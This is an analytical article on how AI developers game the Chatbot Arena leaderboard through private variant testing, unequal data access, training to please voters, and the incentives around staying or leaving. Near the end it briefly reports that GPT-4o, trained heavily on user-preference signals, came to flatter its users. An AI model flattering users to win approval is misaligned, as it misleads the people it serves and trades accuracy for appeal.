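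By 12 April the downloadable version was in 32nd place. It ranked below older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*. The Decoder warned against reading too much into the exact rank, since very few points separated many of the models.

| Version of Maverick | Who could use it | Place on Arena |
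|---|---|---|
| Experimental chat version | Visitors to Arena | 2nd |
| The same version with style control | Visitors to Arena | 5th |
| Released version | Anyone | 32nd |

It is clearer that Meta misled people than that it broke a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena had not expressly forbidden customised versions. Meta had also included "Experimental" in the name of its entry, and Arena had published the entry under that name. But readers could not tell from the name that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download.

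In response to other complaints at the time, Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions and attributed its uneven quality to online services that had not yet set the models up properly. Neither point explains why Meta advertised one version and released another.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a more direct account in a Financial Times interview reported in January 2026. He said the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. LeCun wasn't a neutral witness, since he was leaving to found his own start-up and criticised Meta on several other points in the interview, but his description fits what happened on Arena.

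Maverick and the 27 private variants illustrate different problems, though people often mention them together. Choosing the best of 27 variants adds perhaps 13 to 20 points through luck. In March 2026 the top 20 places alone covered 56 points, so luck is a poor explanation for Maverick's 30-place fall. Before the fall, voters were judging a different model, which Meta had adjusted to please them. More votes would not have corrected this, because they would only have made the wrong model's score more precise.

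Meta's preparation for the launch connects the two. In the abstract of the conference version, Singh and colleagues no longer name the developer, but they describe one that tested 27 private variants before releasing one that took second place, which matches Meta. No one has published the scores of the other 26 variants, so outsiders can't tell how far the experimental version led them or how much of its score of 1,417 came from choosing among the variants.

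The episode also weakened Arena's first answer to the audit, which came only weeks later. Arena said it prevented developers from just reporting their highest test score, because it published a score only for the model they released. But in Maverick's case, it had published a score for a model that people couldn't download. Willison also objected that even when developers release the model Arena scored, they can look at all their private scores before choosing which model to release.

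### Testing once against testing often

Arena's reply refutes the 100-point gain, and the 50-point gain remains a guess about how much variants differ. But the reply does not refute the finding that Meta tested about two dozen variants on the main leaderboard while the public saw one score. Arena estimates that a developer testing on a large scale can gain around 11 points from luck alone, but that this advantage fades as new votes come in. Any gain from finding a better variant is additional and lasting.

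This puts pressure on developers that would prefer not to take part. Suppose two developers have equally good models. One submits a single variant, while the other submits 27 identical copies and publishes the best score. If every entry gets the same number of votes, each of the 28 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the developer that tested once has a 1 in 28 chance of finishing ahead on launch day. With 3,000 votes per entry, its model would have to be about 13 points better to have an even chance.

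If the other company also tests 27 copies, neither has an advantage. Both scores are now too high by about the same amount, both companies have done more work, and Arena's visitors have cast 162,000 votes, 3,000 for each of 54 entries, on a comparison that needed only two entries. Both developers might prefer to test once each, but neither can see how many variants the other has entered. A promise to hold back would therefore be hard to check, and a company that kept it would usually lose to one that broke it.

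When the variants differ, testing them is less wasteful because it helps each company find a model that voters like. But the possible gain is also larger, so companies face more pressure to test. A developer that refuses gives up useful information as well as the chance of a lucky score.

Readers of the leaderboard can't correct for any of this. The calculation is easy, but it requires knowing how many variants a developer tested and how many votes each received, and Arena's printed margin gives neither. Willison wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and the scores of those the developer never released.

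## Training models to please the voters

A developer can also raise its Arena score by training models on the questions visitors ask and the kinds of answers they choose. If this training only moves points between companies, developers are spending money on a contest that leaves most of them where they started. If it also makes models more useful, users benefit, and some developers may not want the contest to end.

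### Who receives the questions

Some of the training material comes from Arena. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep every question the model receives in battles. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers can ask Arena for 20% of the data from the model's battles, including the votes.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from the number of battles that included its models. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and nonprofit groups such as Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI.

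The table groups the 243 models in the audit by licence. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a fully open-source one comes with fewer restrictions on its use. A retired model is one that Arena had stopped, or almost stopped, showing to visitors.

| Type of model | Models | Share of data | Average share per model | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% | 80% |
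| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% | 87.8% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% | 89% |

The amount of data received varies much less between types of model than between companies. The average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight one. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight ones brings the auditors' figure to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

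Arena decides how often each model appears. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from OpenAI and Google each peaked at 34% of the battles the auditors collected in a day. The peak was 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. These peaks are probably somewhat too high. The auditors collected only about 150 battles a day, so a daily rate of around 30% could easily be off by three or four points, and the highest of many noisy readings tends to be an overestimate. But this noise is far too small to explain the tenfold difference between Reka's peak and those of OpenAI and Google.

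Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the site for its users. That is a sensible way to keep visitors, who come partly to use good models for free. It is a poor way to measure the other models. The founders' own paper had proposed choosing each pair of models according to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about it:

priority of a pair ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n+1))

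Here n is the number of previous battles between the pair, and v measures how unpredictable the results are. With equal v, a pair with ten battles gets about 900 times the priority of a pair with 1,000. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that Arena was using this rule.

When Arena retires a model, the developer stops getting data from it. Under the policy at the time of the audit, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series included two newer models, or if more than three developers offered better ones at the same price or less. Arena's public code listed 47 retired models, while the auditors counted 205 that had almost disappeared from battles without notice. Arena has since promised to mark the models it retires. The rates in the table differ by less than ten percentage points, so retirement probably explains less of the inequality than how often Arena shows each model.

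A retired model also keeps a score earned on old questions. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but left early never benefited. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of such a change with four models and two kinds of task. Retiring one model halfway through, just as the tasks changed, reordered the whole ranking. But they chose win rates that made the models' strengths very different, and Arena has hundreds of models to connect old results with new ones. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but does not measure how large it is on Arena.

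Developers can increase their share of the data by entering more models. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Companies with strong models and many variants therefore collect the most prompts. If those prompts help them train better models, Arena will show their next models more often too.

### How much the data helps

Arena's questions are partly predictable. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-exchange conversations that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about a fifth of each month's questions were duplicates or near-duplicates. In January, 7.3% of December's questions reappeared word for word, or 9% counting close paraphrases. A developer gains little from memorising answers when more than 90% of the questions are new, but it can learn what people tend to ask about.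 In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, for example, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

To measure the value of this data, the auditors trained three copies of a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each copy on about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128 examples each. Arena battles supplied none of the examples for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text.

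All three copies then answered the 500 questions in ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's team had built from difficult questions on the site. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and picked the winners. The auditors also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
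| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%, but that percentage depends heavily on the opponent. On the Arena scale, the gain is about 200 points. Against an opponent that the first copy already beat half the time, the same gain would have raised its win rate from 50% to 76%, a relative increase of only about half. In either case, the improvement is large for so little training.

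Arena objected that the experiment did not take place on Arena. It used ArenaHard, which has a fixed list of questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the live site's. But that correlation comes from models that developers had built in the usual ways. It might be weaker for a model trained on the kind of question in the test, particularly if the AI judge rewards some features of the answers more than people do. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps on Arena-like questions, but it doesn't show how many points a developer would gain from real voters.

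The auditors consider their estimate conservative because they believe some companies have five to ten times as much data as the audit used. But there are reasons to expect a smaller effect at the top of the leaderboard. The first 30% of Arena data added 19 percentage points, while the next 40% added only seven, and a small model has more to learn about answering everyday questions than a leading one does. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this data they use for training.

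Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. The scores do show that the copies had not gained general academic knowledge, but a model that had become better at helping people with their questions might also not improve on a multiple-choice exam. A better check would be to have people outside Arena ask the three copies their own questions. If they liked the third copy no better than the first, the training would have been useful only for Arena.

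### What voters reward

Voters like long answers. In August 2024 Arena's staff tried to separate this preference from their judgement of the content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added measures of style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B + g × z)))

The new term z is the difference in style between the two answers, and g is the effect of that difference on the vote. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length of both answers. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 500 gives a z of 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, because the same 20 tokens are much more noticeable in a short answer. The calculation estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together, so a model gets less credit for wins that the length of its answers can explain.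 Li and colleagues made similar adjustments for headings, bold text and lists.

Length had by far the largest effect. With the correction applied, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The correction can go too far. Some answers are longer because they explain more, and voters may prefer them for the explanation. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and planned randomised trials, which could separate the effect of length from that of explanation by varying an answer's length but not its content. Other leaderboards have the same difficulty. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking, also based on human choices, that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

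Tone also affects votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used an AI model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them. Only mildly negative answers failed to beat neutral ones. Correcting for tone and emojis as well as formatting lowered Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7.

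A 64% win rate corresponds to a 100-point lead, nearly twice the gap between first and 20th place in March 2026. A developer can't expect to gain that much just by making its model more cheerful, since the cheerful models may have been better in other ways. But even a small part of that gain would be valuable near the top.

Arena's analysis is only indirect evidence that voters reward flattery, because it measured the tone of the answers and not whether they were what people wanted to hear. A cheerful model can still tell a user that her plan won't work.

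Pleasant answers can also be wrong. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches, and the round one about 64.

Surge sells the judgements of paid evaluators, so it benefits if developers lose faith in unpaid voters. Its 52% disagreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how it chose the votes and counted ties. If reviewers and voters each had to pick one of two answers at random, they would disagree 50% of the time. Yet Arena's votes broadly rank strong models above weak ones, as other tests do, and its founders found good agreement between voters and experts. Surge's sample may have included many close battles, or Surge may have counted it as a disagreement when only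 one side called a tie. The cake pan example shows that a confident error can win, but the 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often that happens.

Another experiment, *Style Over Substance* (2025), makes the concern more plausible. It found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Asking for separate ratings of accuracy and other qualities made AI judges noticeably better at assessing facts, but did not significantly improve crowdsourced human ratings. The human raters weren't Arena's voters, but both groups have the same difficulty spotting factual errors, which, unlike grammatical mistakes, are visible only to someone who knows the fact or looks it up.

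### A race with no finishing line

Suppose that some training raises a score without making the model any better. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analysed what competing developers would do. In their model each developer has a true level of quality, can pay for extra training aimed at the test, and earns a reward that depends only on its rank:

payoff = reward for rank − cost of extra training

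They looked for a Nash equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing only its own effort. If the contest reached one, the ranking would be correct, because better models also gain more from extra training. But then the developer in last place would be paying for training that did not raise its rank, so it would stop. The developer above it could then stop too without being overtaken, and so on up to first place. An equilibrium is therefore possible only if nobody trains for the test.

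That can't last either if overtaking is cheap. Suppose moving from second place to first is worth 4 million dollars and the necessary training costs 1 million. The developer in second place will pay for the training, the leader will respond, and the contest will never settle. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever, for any two neighbours in the ranking, overtaking costs less than the reward for it.

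They also tested how little extra training a model needs to overtake another, using five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model and Winogrande, a fixed test of common sense. Eighteen extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After every model had received the same 3,000 steps of preparation for the test, changing the ranking would have taken an estimated 384,668 more. They got that number by extending fitted curves far beyond the training they ran, so only its rough size is meaningful.

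Arena fits one condition of the theory well because its leading models are so close together. But Arena uses human votes, whereas Chen and colleagues studied a fixed test and left out random error in the scores. They also assume that the extra training does nothing for a model's true quality. Their proof shows how wasteful the contest would be if that assumption held for Arena, but not whether it does.

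### Are the models becoming alike?

A single ranking could also do harm by leading every developer to build the same kind of model. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows how. Suppose an existing model scores 5 on each of two tasks, coding and legal writing, and a new developer has 12 points of ability to divide between them. If the developer puts 6 into each, its model wins 73% of comparisons on both tasks. If it puts all 12 into coding, its model wins almost every coding comparison and almost no legal ones, for an average of 50%. A developer that wants the highest win rate will therefore build the balanced model.

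Users would be better off with the specialist, because they could use it for code and keep the old model for legal work. By Donahue and Raghavan's formula, which allows for users sometimes choosing the wrong model, the specialist gives them a total value of about 17 across the two tasks, compared with 11.5 for the all-rounder. The comparison assumes that a developer can move ability freely between tasks and that users switch models for each task. Someone who used the specialist for everything would get no useful help with legal work.

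People's tastes differ too, and one overall ranking can hide that. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*, in which 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley-Terry method puts *a* first and *f* last, although 40% of users like *f* best. To raise *f*'s rank, its developer would have to make it more like *a*, and those users would lose their favourite model.

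*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) combines a game model with two and a half years of Arena data. In the game, developers divide their investment among several skills, and each developer's payoff is its average chance of beating its rivals minus the cost of the investment. Developers that are equally good at turning money into each skill can build the same model. Those with different advantages may specialise even though the same voters judge them. In one example, each of two developers gets four times as much from investing in its stronger skill as its rival would, and each invests only in that skill.

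The data covered 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Raman and colleagues took the scores of each developer's best model in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. They subtracted the model's overall strength and the general level of each category, then compared the remainders to see where each developer was unusually strong or weak.

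These strengths and weaknesses were no more similar across developers than random shuffling would produce. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed above its expected level in every quarter or below it in every quarter. If the direction were random each quarter, fewer than one such combination would be expected. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, while OpenAI and Anthropic were better at following instructions.

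At the same time, the leading models drew much closer in overall score. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and 50th by 66%. Developers improved most in the categories where they had been weakest. For every extra ten points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next model improved there by about five points more. Developers' individual strengths and weaknesses grew larger at first but have since shrunk, so developers may yet become more alike.

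OpenRouter's traffic has also spread across more developers. The number with a substantial share rose 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026, as measured by an index that counts large developers more heavily than small ones. One kind of model doesn't seem to have replaced all the others.

Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of these changes. Companies also learn from each other's methods and compete for the same customers, so models could have become more similar without Arena. Their comparison also can't detect a change that all developers make together. If every model became wordier and more cheerful, the relative scores might not change. The results are good evidence against the fear that all models now have the same strengths, but the models may still have picked up the same habits.

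The race that Chen and colleagues describe becomes more likely as the gaps narrow, because overtaking a rival takes less training while first place remains just as attractive. Developers can therefore face more pressure to train for the voters even as users get a wider choice of good models.

### When pleasing users is the right aim

Arena responds that people should get models they like. In its reply to the audit, it said that any sizeable rise in a score "has to come from substantial model improvements". Arena's own work on style suggests that length and cheerfulness also raise scores, so this claim is hard to accept unless those count as improvements.

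Votes are a good guide to quality when people can judge an answer by reading it, but a poor one when they would need to check it. A visitor who wants a letter to her landlord can read both drafts and decide which she would rather send. Tone and layout are part of what she asked for, and no expert knows better than she does which letter suits her. A visitor who asks about cake pans would need to check the answers, because she is asking about something she doesn't know.

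Most Arena votes follow a single exchange, so they mostly reflect first impressions. Users may enjoy an enthusiastic answer with emojis at first but find the style tiresome by the hundredth time. A developer could therefore win votes with a style that its regular users come to dislike.

How much a developer gives up to compete on Arena therefore depends on what it sells. A company with a popular chatbot has customers reasonably similar to Arena's visitors, so it would do much of the training that pleases those visitors anyway. A company that sells to law firms or insurers benefits less from this training, because its customers want correct answers about long documents, and at the time of the audit Arena did not accept questions of more than 12,000 characters. If that company makes its model chattier to raise its rank, it may have to undo the change for its customers.

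Some developers may well like the contest as it is. Google received almost a fifth of the data in the audit, its models do relatively well in the conversations that visitors enjoy, and it held the top three places in late November 2026, so it would lose an advantage if the contest ended. The claim that everyone would be better off without the race is most convincing for training that wins votes without helping users, since rivals can cancel out each other's gains. For training that users value, companies like Google have good reason to keep competing, and their interests simply conflict with those of developers that have different customers or less data.

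## Why leaving alone can cost more than staying

A company whose customers don't share the tastes of Arena's voters could stop competing and leave. Unilateral exit means leaving while one's rivals stay, and the argument that it would hurt the company has four premises:

1. A good rank brings customers, investment or attention.
2. The company's rivals will stay on Arena.
3. People who find its models missing will assume that they are weak.
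4. Nothing else, such as a good result on another ranking, will make up for the loss.

The conclusion needs something more, because staying costs money too. Developers pay for testing and for training aimed at voters, and they may lose customers who dislike the result. Leaving alone is a mistake only if

reward from rank + harm from being absent − what other sources restore > cost of staying

These quantities differ between companies, and nobody has measured them well.

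A developer can benefit from a leaderboard without taking first place overall. In their model of the contest, Hays and colleagues assume that a developer gains from leading any list that some group of customers uses, such as models below a certain price. Without this assumption, it would be hard to explain why developers enter models that can't win overall. OpenAI, for example, released several open-weight models in August 2025 that were clearly weaker than its flagship, and later submitted them to Arena. Even a developer with no hope of first place may therefore lose something by leaving.

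The premise about rivals is the safest of the four. Constantin wrote in June 2026 that every major lab used Arena. In the first week of September, IT之家 listed Anthropic in the top three places, Google in eighth, and the Chinese developers Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba in 12th, 20th and 22nd. The one contrary claim comes from AI Productivity's *Claude Opus, Gemini, and GPT-4 Vanish from Chatbot Arena Leaderboard*, which describes flagship models disappearing from the site and suggests that their developers may have withdrawn them. The article names no source, and if Anthropic and Google did leave, they came back.

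### Four ways to leave

A developer can leave Arena to different degrees, and some of them are easier than others.

| Kind of exit | Can a developer do it alone? | What remains on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Ending private tests | Yes | Its released models |
| No longer citing scores | Yes | Its released models and any private tests |
| Withholding access | Only for models that it alone controls | Old scores, at least for a time |
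| Forbidding listing | Uncertain, and too late for copies already released | Depends on whether Arena complies |

A developer can easily stop private testing, since no rule requires it to enter unreleased variants. It gives up early feedback and the chance of a lucky score, but Arena can still rank the developer's models once they are public.

A developer can also leave its rank out of its announcements, but others can still look it up and compare the model with its rivals. In July 2025 Elon Musk called Grok 4, the new model from his company xAI, "the smartest AI in the world". In the Futurism article *Elon Musk Said Grok 4 Was the "Smartest AI in the World"*, Al-Sibai disputed this by pointing to the model's leaderboard scores.

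A developer can go further by withholding access to its model. The software engineer Goedecke explains in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that Arena sends visitors' questions to the big developers' servers and displays the answers, rather than running the models itself. Arena won't stop testing a public model at its developer's request, but it can't test the model if the developer's server blocks the questions. Arena also removes a model from the leaderboard if the developer closes its programming interface within 30 days of launch.

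A developer will find it difficult to refuse Arena while serving everyone else. If it closes its interface, it also turns away its customers. If it blocks only Arena's account, the site might still reach the model through a company that resells it. *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the site's rules, allowed such indirect listings if the reseller disclosed which model it was using and kept it unchanged. The newer rules don't mention them. To be sure of staying off the site, a developer would have to get its resellers to refuse Arena as well.

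Developers of open-weight models can't take this route, because they can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. Meta couldn't have prevented Maverick's 32nd-place ranking by ending its cooperation with Arena, because Arena added the downloadable version itself.

Arena doesn't have to list every open model. Its older policy described the choice as "rather ad-hoc" and based on the community's interest. An open model can therefore probably stay off the leaderboard only if it is obscure.

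### Could a developer forbid the comparison?

Some technology companies restrict comparisons in their terms of service. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors such terms, reports that Luma AI forbids users to "publish benchmarks or performance information" about its services, and it counts clauses of this type on 281 platforms. It also reports that Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, prohibits competitive benchmarking. That count isn't limited to AI developers, so it is weak evidence of how common such clauses are among the companies near the top of Arena.

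Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025 and found that they varied substantially. Several large developers forbid customers to use their services to build competing models. Publishing a comparison is a different matter. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, for example, it still allowed access for benchmarking, according to SQ Magazine.

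A developer could add a ban on public rankings to its terms at any time, but a court might not enforce it. The ban might also damage the company's reputation more than a poor rank would, because readers can think of fewer reasons for forbidding measurement than for a missing score. For open-weight models, a new licence would apply only to future releases.

### Giving up gaming

Restraint and exit are different problems, though both mean doing less on Arena. Restraint means staying on the leaderboard without testing dozens of variants or training to win votes in ways that don't benefit users. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters.

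| | All rivals compete cleanly | All rivals game |
|---|---|---|
| The developer competes cleanly | 10 | 3 |
| The developer games | 11 | 6 |

Gaming the leaderboard raises the developer's payoff from 10 to 11 if no one else does it, and from 3 to 6 if everyone else does. The developer therefore does better by gaming in either case. Its rivals face the same choice, so they all end up with 6 when they could have had 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known kind of collective action problem.

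Gaming still has the higher payoff when only some rivals do it. If a share s of rivals game and the payoffs change linearly between the two columns, a developer gets 11 − 5s by gaming and 10 − 7s by refraining, a difference of 1 + 2s. The advantage shrinks as fewer rivals game, but it is still 1 when none do.

Developers release models repeatedly, however, which could help them keep an informal truce. A company that broke the truce would gain 1 at that launch. If its rivals responded by gaming too, it would lose 4 at every later launch, because everyone would get 6 instead of 10. Most companies would decide that breaking the truce wasn't worth it. The threat of retaliation works only if rivals notice the breach, so a truce would be much easier to keep if Arena published the number of variants each developer tests.

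### Leaving together

Leaving is easier to observe than gaming, since anyone can see that a model is missing. One developer that stops gaming the leaderboard doesn't reduce its influence, but if many developers leave, the leaderboard becomes less useful to readers and being absent from it becomes less embarrassing.

Suppose a share k of a developer's rivals stays on Arena, and the developer's payoff is 10k − 4 if it stays and 8 − 11k if it leaves. These numbers are also invented.

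| Share of rivals that stays | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | −3 |
| 80% | 4 | −0.8 |
| 57% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0% | −4 | 8 |

A developer does better by leaving Arena when its payoff from leaving, 8 − 11k, is greater than its payoff from staying, 10k − 4. This happens when k, the share of its rivals on Arena, is below 12/21, or about 0.57, so a developer with ten rivals should leave only if at least five of them leave too. Economists call this a coordination game because each party does best by doing what most of the others do. A developer that leaves alone while everyone else stays sees its payoff fall from 6 to −3, and one that returns alone after everyone has left sees it fall from 8 to −4. Either situation can therefore last, although all the developers prefer the one without the leaderboard.

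In a coordination game, developers mainly need confidence in one another. They wouldn't have to punish anyone for returning, because nobody would want to. That makes joint exit look easier than joint restraint, but there are two problems with it.

A partial exodus could leave every developer worse off. If half of a developer's rivals stay (k = 0.5), leaving is worth 2.5 and staying is worth 1, but both are below the 6 that developers had when nobody left. Leaving improves on that only if 8 − 11k is greater than 6, which means that fewer than about 18% of rivals stay. Open-weight models make this hard. In the audit by Singh and colleagues, 124 of the 243 models could be downloaded, and their developers couldn't have removed them from the leaderboard. Counting models exaggerates the problem, because most of the leading ones were proprietary, but a leaderboard that can list many models without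 their developers' consent will never be empty.

The other problem is that readers might keep consulting Arena after the major developers had left. The formula's payoff of −4 for a lone returner rests on the assumption that first place on a deserted leaderboard is worthless. Suppose instead that newspapers still reported the winner, and a lone returner would earn 9. It would return, because staying away earns only 8. If the payoff from staying then falls evenly from 9 to 6 as the others come back, it equals 9 − 3k, which exceeds the payoff from leaving by 1 + 8k whatever the rivals do. All the developers therefore return, and each gets 6 again. Leaving is then a prisoner's dilemma as well, and a joint departure would need some way to stop members from returning. Such an agreement between competitors raises legal questions.

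It is hard to know which version is more realistic. Visitors come to Arena partly to try famous models, so a ranking without Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would probably lose much of its audience. A little-known company might still be glad to rank first. If only one or two of the big developers left, a developer that returned would gain more from first place, because it would still be beating several well-known companies.

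### Why a missing score can look like a bad one

A developer might leave because it dislikes the contest, but readers can't see its motives. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why silence can be so damaging. They studied sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it if they wish.

Five hypothetical developers have models that deserve grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each can publish its true grade at no cost or stay silent. Readers know the range of grades, and they assume that a silent developer's grade is the average of the unpublished ones.

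| Grades not yet published | What readers assume about each | Who now gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Whenever a good developer publishes its grade, the average grade of those that haven't published falls, which gives another developer a reason to publish. In the end only the worst developer is silent, so readers correctly take silence to mean a grade of 1. If a developer with a grade of 5 refused to publish on principle, readers would assume it had a grade of 1 too. Issuing a statement that the ranking is unfair wouldn't set it apart, because a developer with a grade of 1 could issue the same statement.

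This is the most rigorous support for the third premise, but it depends on four conditions, none of which Arena fully meets. Publishing must be free, everyone must have a grade to publish, and readers must have no other information and think carefully about why someone hasn't published.

Suppose competing on Arena hurts each developer as much as losing 1.2 grades, perhaps because the training it needs annoys the developer's regular customers. The best developer still publishes, because it gets 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 by publishing and only 3 by staying silent. The average of the others drops to 2.5, so the developer with a grade of 4 publishes too and gets 2.8. The remaining grades are 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2. The developer with a grade of 3 would get only 1.8 by publishing, so it stays silent and the process stops. Readers now assume that an absent model has a grade of 2, so a decent developer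 can stay away without looking like the worst. The more competing hurts a developer, the more reason it has to stay away.

Some developers also have no score for innocent reasons, and others can hide among them. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed this effect in 1985 for managers whose investors can't tell whether the managers have any information to disclose. In the five-grade example, suppose half the developers at each grade have never been tested. Tested developers with grades of 1 or 2 then stay silent, those with 3 or more publish, and readers estimate a silent developer's grade at about 2.6. If only a fifth have never been tested, the estimate falls to about 2.1.

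Dye's argument applies more to an unknown start-up or a university group than to OpenAI. Nobody would believe that OpenAI had accidentally failed to get a model tested, particularly after its models had been on the site for years. But readers also know far more about OpenAI from using ChatGPT, reading other rankings or asking colleagues. If a developer is already known to be good, a missing score changes its reputation less. Fame therefore makes an absence more noticeable but less informative, and the theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

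Readers also have to make the inference. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people do in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a set of laboratory experiments very close to the example above. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate. Players generally revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. But many guessers weren't suspicious enough when the other player said nothing, and guessed too high. They improved with repeated feedback.

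This weakens the premise for casual readers, who get little feedback and may not notice that a model is missing, whereas the players in the experiment knew that somebody was withholding a number. Reporters and investors who follow dozens of launches are more like the players who got feedback, and they may well ask why a company has stopped competing. Casual readers can still hurt the developer without judging its model to be weak, because someone who picks a chatbot from the top of a list won't consider one that isn't on it.

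### What pressure looks like inside the companies

The best-documented case of pressure is at OpenAI. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on Arena. Chief executive Sam Altman then declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", as Tangermann reported in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*.

According to the original Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reprints in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, Altman's instruction was to make better use of "user signals". These include the choices ChatGPT's users make when the service shows them two answers. He mentioned Arena as an example of where this should lead. Without this context, the quotation suggests that the ranking was the goal.

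OpenAI had already seen the connection while developing GPT-4o, when it trained some versions heavily on these choices. Those versions showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to people who had worked on the model. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on Arena, voters liked it far more than the company had expected. After its release in May 2024, GPT-4o took first place with record scores and helped increase daily use of ChatGPT. Engineers kept relying on the same signals, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI was dealing with a crisis over the model's flattery of its users.

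OpenAI would have had a reason to train this way even without Arena, because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users and the training made them come back. The memo shows that OpenAI's chief executive cared about the rank, but not that customers would have left if the rank had disappeared. For a company with such a large audience, Arena may be mostly a public measure of something it already wants.

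Edwin Chen, chief executive of Surge AI, made a stronger claim about customers in the Lenny's Podcast episode *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025). He said business customers ask sales staff why they should buy a model that is only fifth on Arena. He also said researchers had told him they could get promoted only by climbing the leaderboard, even though they expected this to make their models less accurate. If that is common, even people who have no say in whether their company stays on the leaderboard are under pressure to climb it.

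Chen works with all the leading labs, so he is in a position to hear such things. But he is reporting other people's conversations, and he sells an alternative to Arena's unpaid voters. His account of business customers also fits poorly with the evidence that they look at price and results on their own work. Some of them may ask about a rank to negotiate and then buy the model anyway.

xAI seems to have made a similar effort. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, Business Insider reported in July 2025 that contractors had worked to improve Grok 3's coding rank using tasks that resembled those on one of Arena's leaderboards. Arena's chief executive responded that collecting data through contractors was a normal part of developing a model. That may be true, but it also means a developer can't expect Arena to discourage its rivals from doing the same.

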